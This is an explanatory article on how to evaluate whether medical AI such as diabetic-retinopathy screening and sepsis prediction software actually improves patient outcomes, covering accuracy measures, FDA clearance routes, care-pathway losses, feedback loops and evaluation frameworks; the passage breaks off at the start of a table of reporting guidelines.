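# Evaluating the clinical impact of AI-enabled care: follow-up, care pathways, cost and access

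## Accuracy, clinical benefit and the care pathway

AI-enabled care is medical care in which an artificial intelligence system performs or supports at least one step, such as looking for eye disease in a photograph, marking a suspicious area on a mammogram, or estimating which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. Evaluating its clinical impact means finding out whether patients end up healthier than they would have been without the AI, or get equally good care sooner, more cheaply or closer to home. This is separate from measuring the AI's accuracy, because even software that identifies eye disease correctly in nearly every photograph can save patients' sight only if someone acts on the results and the patients turn up for treatment.

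### How accuracy works

Accuracy is how closely an AI's output matches a reference diagnosis. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. At ten US primary care practices, clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients, and expert graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used those to determine who had referable disease, meaning disease severe enough that a screening programme sends the patient to a specialist. The researchers had both an AI result and a reference diagnosis for 819 people.

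| | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| AI negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the AI flags, here 173 of 198, or 87%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 556 of 621, or 90%. Both are calculated from the columns of the table, which group people by their true condition. A doctor who has only the AI's result needs the predictive values, which are calculated from the rows. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 173 of 238, or 73%. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 556 of 581, or 96%.

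Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is among the people screened (its prevalence), as well as on the software:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

About 24% of the people in the IDx-DR table had referable disease, partly because the researchers recruited patients with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. A newer product, AEYE-DS, has higher sensitivity and specificity. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) ran three trials of it for its manufacturer, reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. In the largest, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 91%, but the positive predictive value was only 60% because 12.3% of participants had the disease. In a population where 3% have it, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 25% for the same software,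 so three of every four referrals would be false alarms.

Much diagnostic software computes a score and reports a positive result if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The area under the curve (AUC), another commonly reported figure, summarizes performance over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a clinic has to run the software at one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee that the chosen threshold is a good one. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found products on the US market with high AUCs but very low sensitivity or specificity.

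Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test the software. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had earlier reached 97% sensitivity and an AUC of 0.980 on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower figure of 87% to tougher reference images, pictures taken by novices, and patients recruited as they came. The 87% also excludes 33 participants whom the reading centre had graded but for whom the software could not get a good enough picture. Ten of them had referable disease, and counting those ten as missed lowers sensitivity to 83%. Whether a clinic would miss such patients depends on what it does when their photographs fail.

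### Software that decides and software that advises

IDx-DR is autonomous, meaning that it issues its result without a clinician reviewing the image. Most medical AI advises a clinician, who then makes the decision. The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes the codes that US clinicians bill with, classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous in *CPT Appendix S*. Under the current wording, assistive software detects relevant data without drawing conclusions, and augmentative software analyses or quantifies data to produce something clinically meaningful. Both need a clinician's interpretation and report, while autonomous software does not. A revised version, which changes the distinction between assistive and augmentative, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*.

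When software is autonomous, the accuracy of its output is the accuracy of the diagnosis the patient receives. A clinician using advisory software may overrule a correct output or accept a wrong one, so an evaluation of that software should compare how clinicians perform with and without it.

Manufacturers seldom report testing their AI radiology products with a human operator. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the regulatory summaries of 717 products and found that 56 (8%) described such testing. The true share of products tested this way may be higher, because the summaries vary in how much they disclose.

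### One patient, several kinds of result

A care pathway is the sequence of steps from being eligible for care to receiving treatment and its result. For example, a 59-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and no eye symptoms is eligible for regular screening. At a routine visit, a nurse photographs her retinas and the software reports referable disease. Her doctor has to tell her and refer her, the eye clinic has to find her an appointment, and she has to keep it. A specialist then examines her and treats her if the software was right and the disease is advanced enough to need treatment. The result is whether she can still read and drive some years later.

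An evaluator could take a measurement at almost any point on that path. Whether she attended the eye clinic and how many days she waited are process measures, which describe what care she got and how fast. Her eyesight is a patient outcome, a result she experiences herself. The usual US definitions come from a glossary written jointly by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The glossary, *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016), defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives", and a clinical benefit as a positive effect on any of those.

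Surrogate endpoints fall between process and outcome measures. Trials use them as substitutes for a direct measure of how the patient is doing. The thickness of the woman's retina on a scan could serve as one. She cannot feel it, but swelling there threatens her central vision, and a scan next month is much quicker than waiting years to see whether she loses sight. A surrogate can be relied on only as far as the evidence shows that changing it changes the outcome. Sensitivity and specificity describe the test rather than the patient, so they belong to none of these classes. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group classifies them under "analytical validation", which it says does not validate a test's usefulness.

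Benefit is also the difference between the pathway with AI and the comparator pathway, which is the care the patient would have had otherwise. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Software that catches 87% of referable disease could do a great deal of good for someone who would have had no examination at all, but it may add nothing for someone who already sees a careful specialist every year.

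The IDx-DR trial was not designed to detect a benefit of either size and could not have done so. Clinic staff never saw the software's results during the study, so those results could not bias the accuracy estimate or change anyone's care.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, partly on the basis of that trial. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Most AI products reach the US market with less evidence, usually through premarket notification, known as 510(k). FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety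 and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data may come from patients, but bench tests and software validation also count. The manufacturer does not have to prove that the device improves patient outcomes.

A predicate may itself have entered by 510(k), so clearances can form a chain, each based on an earlier device. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate can use the FDA's De Novo route, which creates a category that later devices can join. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came by 510(k),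 40 by De Novo and 21 by premarket approval. A single De Novo grant in 2018, for software that alerts stroke teams to a blocked artery, created a category that has since had 85 more clearances.

Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public clearance documents for 903 AI devices listed by August 2024. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that there had been none for 218. The documents for the other 180 did not say whether there had been one. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised, and only 183 of the devices studied had a published sensitivity.

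Retinal software faces stricter written requirements. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires manufacturers of this type of device to test sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected conditions of use. The label must warn that the device gives a screening diagnosis only, that advising the patient to get follow-up care is critical, and that the device does not treat the disease. These warnings reflect the fact that benefit depends on later steps, but the regulation does not require manufacturers to show that those steps happen.

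There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. If good evidence already shows that finding and treating a disease early saves sight, then a test that finds it accurately ought to save sight too. Requiring a trial that measures blindness for every new camera and algorithm would delay useful products by years. Alshahrani points out that 510(k) is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of every kind, and that heavy use of it is not in itself a sign of weak oversight. However, the argument assumes that the rest of the care pathway works, and a premarket file contains little about that. The argument is also weaker for diseases where good evidence does not yet show that treatment after an early warning helps. None of these figures cover Europe, which has different reviewing organisations and rules.

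### The 2026 census of outcome evidence

Trials that manufacturers or hospitals run before or after clearance could still provide evidence of benefit. In August 2026, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues published a count of this evidence in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

The researchers compiled a list, without duplicates, of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, using the agency's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. They then ran an automated search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, pairing device and manufacturer names with outcome terms such as mortality and readmission. They also extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, looked up the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, and searched PubMed for papers carrying those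 numbers. Reviewers sorted each trial by its primary endpoint, which counted as patient-centred if it measured deaths, major illness, hospital admissions, quality of life, daily functioning or burdensome symptoms.

Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 34 of 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had results posted on the registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and 3 (0.2%) had been tested on patient-centred outcomes. The primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of the 34 trials and a process measure in 3. They count sensitivity and specificity as surrogates, which is a looser use of the word than the FDA glossary's. Industry sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

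The search behind the headline result could have missed trials because it relied mainly on documents that manufacturers file to get clearance. If a university hospital tests a product two years later, its trial will not appear in those documents, and the PubMed search would find the paper only if it contained the product's name and the right outcome words. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look systematically for unregistered studies, could not open every FDA summary, and had no access to manufacturers' unpublished work. Sorting by primary endpoint also leaves out any trial that recorded deaths or strokes as a secondary result. The label "prospective" is slightly inaccurate too, since the paper's own breakdown lists 4 of the 34 trials as retrospective.

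The denominator is less worrying because Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted a similar total of 1,430 authorisations to the end of December 2025. But nobody would expect a mortality trial for every item on the list. By Alshahrani's count, about a quarter of entries are scanners and other imaging equipment, where the AI typically sharpens the image or positions the patient, and many others are new versions of an existing product.

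So "3 of 1,357" counts only the devices for which this method could find public evidence of a patient-outcome trial. It doesn't show that the other 1,354 devices fail to help patients. It also can't show that AI devices have less evidence behind them than other medical devices, because there is no matching count for devices without AI. Still, even a large undercount would barely change the broad conclusion. If the search missed nine of every ten devices with a patient-outcome trial, the true number would be 30, and about 98% of authorised devices would still have none.

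## Tracing where benefit is lost between an AI result and the patient

Few AI devices have a public trial that measured patient outcomes, but an evaluator can still estimate how much good one is likely to do. The method is to follow patients along the care pathway and work out how many remain after each step:

Benefit = people eligible × share reached × share with a usable image or record × prevalence × sensitivity × share who attend × share treated × effect of treatment − harms from false positives and overdiagnosis

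The share reached is the proportion of eligible people who get the test. Each later share applies only to people who got through the previous step, so the attendance figure should describe people whom the software correctly flagged, not everyone it flagged. The effect of treatment is the average gain per person treated, such as years of sight saved, and harms must be measured in the same unit to be subtracted from it. Overdiagnosis means finding real disease that would never have troubled the patient, who may then be treated without benefit.

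Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, gets a usable photograph of each, and 100 of them have referable disease. Software with 87% sensitivity, the figure from the IDx-DR trial, flags 87 of the 100. If 18.2% of those attend the eye clinic, about 16 see a specialist. The clinic could then buy better software or improve its follow-up:

| | Sensitivity | Attendance | People with disease who see a specialist |
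|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 87% | 18.2% | 16 of 100 |
| Better software | 97% | 18.2% | 18 of 100 |
| Better follow-up | 87% | 35.9% | 31 of 100 |

Both attendance rates come from a randomised trial of AI eye screening in northern Tanzania. Doubling any factor in a multiplication doubles the result, so the potential gain from each factor depends on how much it can grow. At the lower attendance rate, only 18 people would see a specialist even if the software were perfect, whereas 87 would if attendance were perfect. This calculation doesn't account for how hard or expensive each improvement would be.

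The same clinic has 900 people without referable disease. At 91% specificity, the software wrongly flags 81 of them, so 87 of its 168 positive results are correct, a positive predictive value of about 52%. In a clinic of the same size where only 2% of people have the disease, that value would be about 16%, with about 17 correct referrals and 88 false alarms.

### Images the software cannot use

Clinics rarely get a usable eye photograph of every patient. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using Google's software for diabetic retinopathy. Nurses had previously sent their photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a result, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate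 in a lab*. The software could in principle return one in under ten minutes.

The designers of the eye-screening software had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and lost time retaking or editing them. Images also had to be sent to the cloud for processing, so a slow connection delayed the whole queue. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

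A strict quality threshold can raise measured accuracy while reducing the share of patients who get a result, so an evaluator needs both numbers. Failed photographs can also overload the eye clinic. Suppose the photographs of 200 of the 1,000 people fail and the clinic refers all 200. Among the other 800, the software flags about 70 people correctly and 65 wrongly. The eye clinic then gets about 335 referrals, 60% of them only because a photograph failed, instead of the 168 it would get if every photograph were usable. If one in ten of those 200 people has referable disease, the share of referred people who have it falls from 52% to 27%.

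The one-in-ten figure is a guess, because people with ungradable images differ from everyone else. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that in Scotland's screening programme they were older, averaging 72. Of 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable, 62% had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10% had some, and 28% still had ungradable images. Studies of AI screening often exclude these people. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 review, cites a count of nearly 31 studies that left ungradable images out of their results.

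Human graders, like software, cannot grade some poor-quality photographs. In Australian primary care and endocrinology clinics, software could not grade 13.4% of images and human graders could not grade 15.6%, according to *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence based diabetic retinopathy* (2025).

Reports from Thailand after the 2020 study were more encouraging. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software's sensitivity for vision-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image, and specificity was almost identical. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight. In the commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee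 (2022) pointed out that slow internet and camera trouble still had no validated solution, and they called advantages such as better attendance after referral "implied but unproven".

Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*, did measure attendance. At one community hospital, AI and trained staff graded photographs in alternate weeks for 32 weeks, on a digital platform that also tracked referrals. The software referred 201 of the 645 people it screened. A retinal specialist who re-read the images agreed with 129 of those referrals and found 5 more cases among the 444 people the software had cleared. By the specialist's reading, 134 people had vision-threatening disease, and 115 of them (86%) were flagged and attended the referral centre. That is far better than 16 in 100,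 mostly because 89% of the people correctly referred attended. The researchers recorded no system failures or interruptions.

The hospital's results do not show that AI raised attendance. In the weeks when staff did the grading, 72.7% of people referred on the spot attended (8 of 11), and one more attendee would have raised that to 82%. Staff gave another 164 patients an appointment with a visiting ophthalmologist, and only 116 had the examination. Rajavithi Hospital plans a larger comparison of AI and manual screening, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, with 34,500 patients across 13 health districts. The study's registry entry lists it as not yet enrolling.

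### Patients unlike those in the original study

When software moves to a new clinic, its sensitivity and specificity can change, as can the prevalence of disease. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) notes that performance can shift with the way staff take photographs, the calibration of the camera and the mix of patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of seven algorithms on more than 311,000 images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and only three of the seven matched or beat human graders at finding moderate or worse disease.

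Sensitivity also depends on how disease is defined. In a Dutch diabetes programme covered by the same review, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% for referable disease under a European grading scheme and 68% under an international one. The sensitivity and prevalence used in the multiplication therefore have to come from the same definition, or the result will not describe any real group of patients.

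### Results that arrive too late

A correct result is of little use to a doctor who has already reached the same conclusion. This happens easily with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from electronic health records. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order goes into the record, and the software raises its estimate of the risk. Part of the software's accuracy therefore comes from the doctor's own suspicion, even though it uses only information available at the time.

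*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations as evidence of the size of the problem. The models in that study used only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, yet came close to published benchmarks for models that use the full record.

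They also cite tests of two versions of a sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of health record software. The early version had an AUC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers dropped the predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than random. For an updated version, researchers instead dropped predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and the AUC fell only slightly, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

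The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is only a rough measure of how much the early model relied on doctors, because an earlier cut-off also changes which patients and predictions remain in the test, and doctors may suspect sepsis before they write anything down. Still, anyone evaluating a warning system should replace ordinary sensitivity in the multiplication with the share of cases flagged early enough for staff to do something they were not already doing.

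### Clinicians who ignore the output or trust it too much

A timely result still has to change someone's decision. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides this part of the pathway into whether the clinician considers the output, what the clinician decides, and whether the patient then receives the intended treatment. Routine records often don't distinguish these steps. A record that a model was installed does not show that anyone looked at its output. Even when a patient's treatment matches the recommendation, the clinician might have chosen it anyway. If the treatment differs, the clinician may have disagreed, or may have agreed but the patient refused or the hospital had no bed.

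An average rate can also hide which patients are lost at a step. Suppose doctors act on 80 of 100 correct warnings. Patients lose little if the 20 dismissed warnings concern the mildest cases, but much more if they concern the patients who would have benefited most. The multiplication uses 80% in both cases. When the people lost at a step differ from those who continue, the evaluator should work through the pathway separately for each risk group and add up the results.

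Getting clinicians to follow the software more often would not always help. They may override a recommendation because they have information the model lacks, and they may accept bad advice, a tendency known as automation bias. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In about 7% of consultations, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong AI advice. An evaluator who counted only how often the experts took the advice would have recorded those cases as successes.

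### No treatment at the end

Patients who attend follow-up can still go untreated if there are too few specialists. When Google began its work in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. At the 31.5% referral rate that Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later found, meeting that target would generate about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist. General eye doctors could see some of these patients, but Yuan and Lee warned that specialist care might be unavailable even if AI increased screening and attendance.

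The effect of treatment can also be close to zero, either because doctors cannot effectively prevent the event the software predicts or because treatment works no better early than late. Better sensitivity cannot compensate for that, and false alarms still do harm.

### Predictions that change their own accuracy

Treatment can prevent a predicted event and make a good prediction look wrong. Detecting retinopathy in a photograph does not have this problem, because later treatment does not change whether the photograph shows the disease.

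Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of software that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning goes down as a false alarm. Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would develop low blood pressure. Staff treat everyone flagged and prevent 40 of the 60 events:

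| | If nobody acts on the warnings | After staff act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 60 | 20 |
| Events among the 900 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Measured positive predictive value | 60% | 20% |
| Measured sensitivity | 75% | 50% |
| Measured negative predictive value | 98% | 98% |

The software is the same in both columns, but 40 patients are better off in the second. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might switch the software off.

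In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) produced this effect in simulations. They took a published prediction model and altered the patient data as if some flagged patients had received extra treatment that prevented some of their adverse events. The measured AUC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In further simulations, a 16-percentage-point rise in the chance of treatment distorted measured sensitivity by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%.

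Their correction adds the prevented events back to the observed ones. In the blood pressure example, adding the 40 prevented events to the 20 observed among the 100 flagged patients restores the positive predictive value to 60%. Arriving at the figure of 40 requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, and no one can fully check whether such an estimate accounts for every other difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes that the software influences care only through its alerts, so the negative predictive value stays the same.

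The opposite error is more dangerous, because a harmful policy can make a model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare end-stage patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

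Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. When everyone got radiotherapy, 70 patients in the slow-growing group and 50 in the fast-growing group survived six months. Under the new policy, 70 in the slow-growing group still survive, but only 30 in the fast-growing group do. Twenty more people have died, yet the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups now differ more in survival.

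The authors call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. They also show that the change in AUC has no fixed meaning. If the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups, the meaning depends on the old policy and on which patients now get treatment:

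| Patients treated under the model | Policy before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those expected to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the blood pressure example in the last. Few hospitals treated everyone alike before they had a model, so the table cannot replace measuring what happened to patients. But harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even with ordinary treatment effects in van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

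A second common check on a model is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks. In a calibrated model, 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has had no effect on patients' outcomes, either because nobody's treatment changed or because the changes made no difference. A calibration check would detect the problem with the radiotherapy policy, since the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which 30% now survive. It would also show a change after a successful warning system went live, so poor calibration alone is not a reason to withdraw a model.

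Retraining on new data can make matters worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone whose chance of survival a model puts below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts 0% for similar patients and would keep doing so even if ECMO had improved. The same loop can occur without AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, which then comes true.

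### Why accuracy still matters

A poor model limits how much patients can benefit from the later steps in care. With the weakest of the seven algorithms tested on US veterans, at most 51 of 100 people with referable disease could reach a specialist through a positive result, even if everyone who tested positive attended. The early Epic sepsis model raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations at a large academic centre but missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis (*From Algorithm to Bedside*, 2026), so faster responses to its alerts could not have helped the patients it missed.

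Accuracy also becomes more valuable as the rest of the pathway improves. If 18.2% of referred patients attend, raising sensitivity from 87% to 97% gets about two more of every 100 people with the disease to a specialist. The gain is about four people at 35.9% attendance and about nine at the 89% recorded in the Thai community hospital. A programme that loses most of its patients after referral should usually work on follow-up first, while one where nearly everyone attends may gain more from better software.

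## Choosing outcomes and an evaluation framework

Tracing the care pathway identifies something to measure at every step, usually more than an evaluator can collect. Several frameworks can help narrow the choice. Most predate modern medical AI and address different problems, so an evaluator who follows only one will probably miss something important.

### Six levels of diagnostic efficacy

In 1991 Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury set out six levels for judging diagnostic imaging. They argued that a scan should achieve more than a good picture or an accurate reading.

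| Level | Question | Example from eye screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Does the equipment give a usable, repeatable result? | Share of photographs the software can grade |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does the result match the patient's true condition? | Sensitivity and specificity |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the result change the clinician's diagnosis? | Share of patients whose doctor revises the diagnosis |
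| 4. Therapeutic | Does it change the treatment plan? | Share of patients whose plan changes |
| 5. Patient outcome | Are patients healthier? | Vision lost within three years |
| 6. Societal | Is the benefit to society worth the cost? | Cost per year of good sight gained |

In this scheme, success at one level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. The IDx-DR trial, for instance, provides evidence at level 2. Van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted the levels for AI software by splitting the first into technical feasibility and potential clinical use. In 2020 only 36 of 100 radiology AI products had any peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy, according to *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?*

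The levels do not fit all AI equally well. Autonomous software makes a diagnosis without a clinician, so there is no change in a clinician's diagnosis to measure at level 3. Other software may help patients without changing any diagnosis, for example by returning a result in ten minutes instead of ten weeks. The levels also start with a patient who is already being imaged, so they leave out people who never get screened.

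*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, "local efficacy", because results from one hospital may not hold in another.

### Quality of care, reach and abandonment

Avedis Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966) divides the evidence about a health service into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what the service has, such as cameras, trained staff and an eye clinic nearby. Process is what staff do for patients, and outcome is what happens to patients' health.

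Donabedian regarded outcomes as the final test of care, but he noted that they can take years to appear and that many things besides medical care affect them. Process data arrive sooner and help to locate faults, but a clinic can carry out every step correctly and still do no good if the steps don't work. His 1966 paper deals with care between doctor and patient and leaves out the delivery of care to whole communities, so an evaluator who follows it closely has no reason to count people who never come to the clinic.

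Russell Glasgow, Thomas Vogt and Shawn Boles addressed that gap in 1999 with RE-AIM, which they designed for health promotion programmes. A stop-smoking course, for example, can work well for the volunteers in a trial and still barely affect smoking in the wider population. RE-AIM has five parts:

- Reach is the share of eligible people who take part, and how closely they resemble those who don't.
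- Effectiveness covers the benefits and harms to participants.
- Adoption is the share of clinics or other organisations that take the programme up.
- Implementation is how consistently they deliver it, and at what cost.
- Maintenance is whether the effects and the programme last.

If 20% of a region's clinics adopt an eye-screening service, and those clinics screen 40% of their eligible patients, the service reaches about 8% of eligible people in the region. Improving the software cannot help the other 92%. RE-AIM is less useful for finding out what went wrong after screening. A poor effectiveness result could come from missed disease, missed appointments or a treatment that doesn't work, and the framework doesn't separate these causes.

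Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017) built the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) to explain why health technologies so often fail to become routine. They drew on a literature review and case studies of six technology programmes, including video consultations and GPS tracking for people with dementia. An assessor rates seven things as simple, complicated or complex: the medical condition, the technology, its value to developers and patients, the people who must use it, the organisation, the wider political and regulatory context, and how all of these change over time. Programmes that were complex in several of these areas seldom became routine.

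The Thai clinics that Beede and colleagues studied would have scored badly on several counts, including lighting and internet speed. A NASSS assessment before launch could well have predicted the problems that followed, but not how much sight the service would save. A technology that is simple in all seven NASSS areas could be widely adopted without helping patients.

### Frameworks for buyers

Hospitals and health systems often decide what to pay for using health technology assessment, a structured review of a technology's clinical, economic, organisational and ethical effects. *Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence in medical imaging (MAS-AI)* (Fasterholdt, Kjølhede and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method for AI. It draws on a literature review, interviews with leading Danish AI researchers, and two workshops with decision makers, patient organisations and researchers.

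MAS-AI has nine domains. Assessors first describe the health problem, the technology, and the ethical and legal issues. They then assess safety, clinical effects, economics, effects on the organisation, and patients' experience. *Applying the Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI) Framework* extends the model beyond imaging to software that schedules surgery in Italy.

Fasterholdt, Schrøder and colleagues (2026), in *Validity and transferability of Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 95 people in Denmark, Canada and Italy to rate the importance of the model's domains and the topics within them. Every domain met the researchers' threshold in all three countries, with at least 70% of respondents rating it moderately or highly important. The Italian respondents rated some topics less important, and only 63% of them rated equity moderately or highly important.

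This is a weak test, because few people at a workshop on healthcare AI would call safety unimportant. The ratings do not show whether two teams using MAS-AI to assess the same product would agree, or whether hospitals that use MAS-AI buy better software.

In the UK, buyers can use NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018). NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. The current version of the framework dates from August 2022 and contains 21 standards. NICE sorts products by risk, and eye-screening software falls in the highest of three tiers. For a product in that tier, the company has to:

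- describe the target population, expected uptake, current care pathway and proposed pathway
- provide evidence of effectiveness and a successful UK pilot
- agree a plan with the buyer for monitoring use and changes in performance
- estimate the effect on budgets, and cost-effectiveness too if the financial risk is high.

A pilot can include a period in "silent mode", when the software runs on local patients' data but staff do not use its results. This tests the software's accuracy under local conditions but cannot show any effect on care.

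Buyers do not have to use the framework, and NICE warns that meeting the standards does not mean NICE endorsement or regulatory approval. NICE expects its next update to follow reforms by the UK medical device regulator. Those reforms may now speed up because the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating healthcare AI (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

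Neither MAS-AI nor NICE prescribes a way to forecast benefit, whereas Stanford's FURM assessments include a simulation of it.

### Reporting guidelines

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what researchers must disclose so that readers can judge their study. It does not set a standard for the results. Three of them cover successive stages of testing AI on patients:

| Guideline | Year | What it covers |
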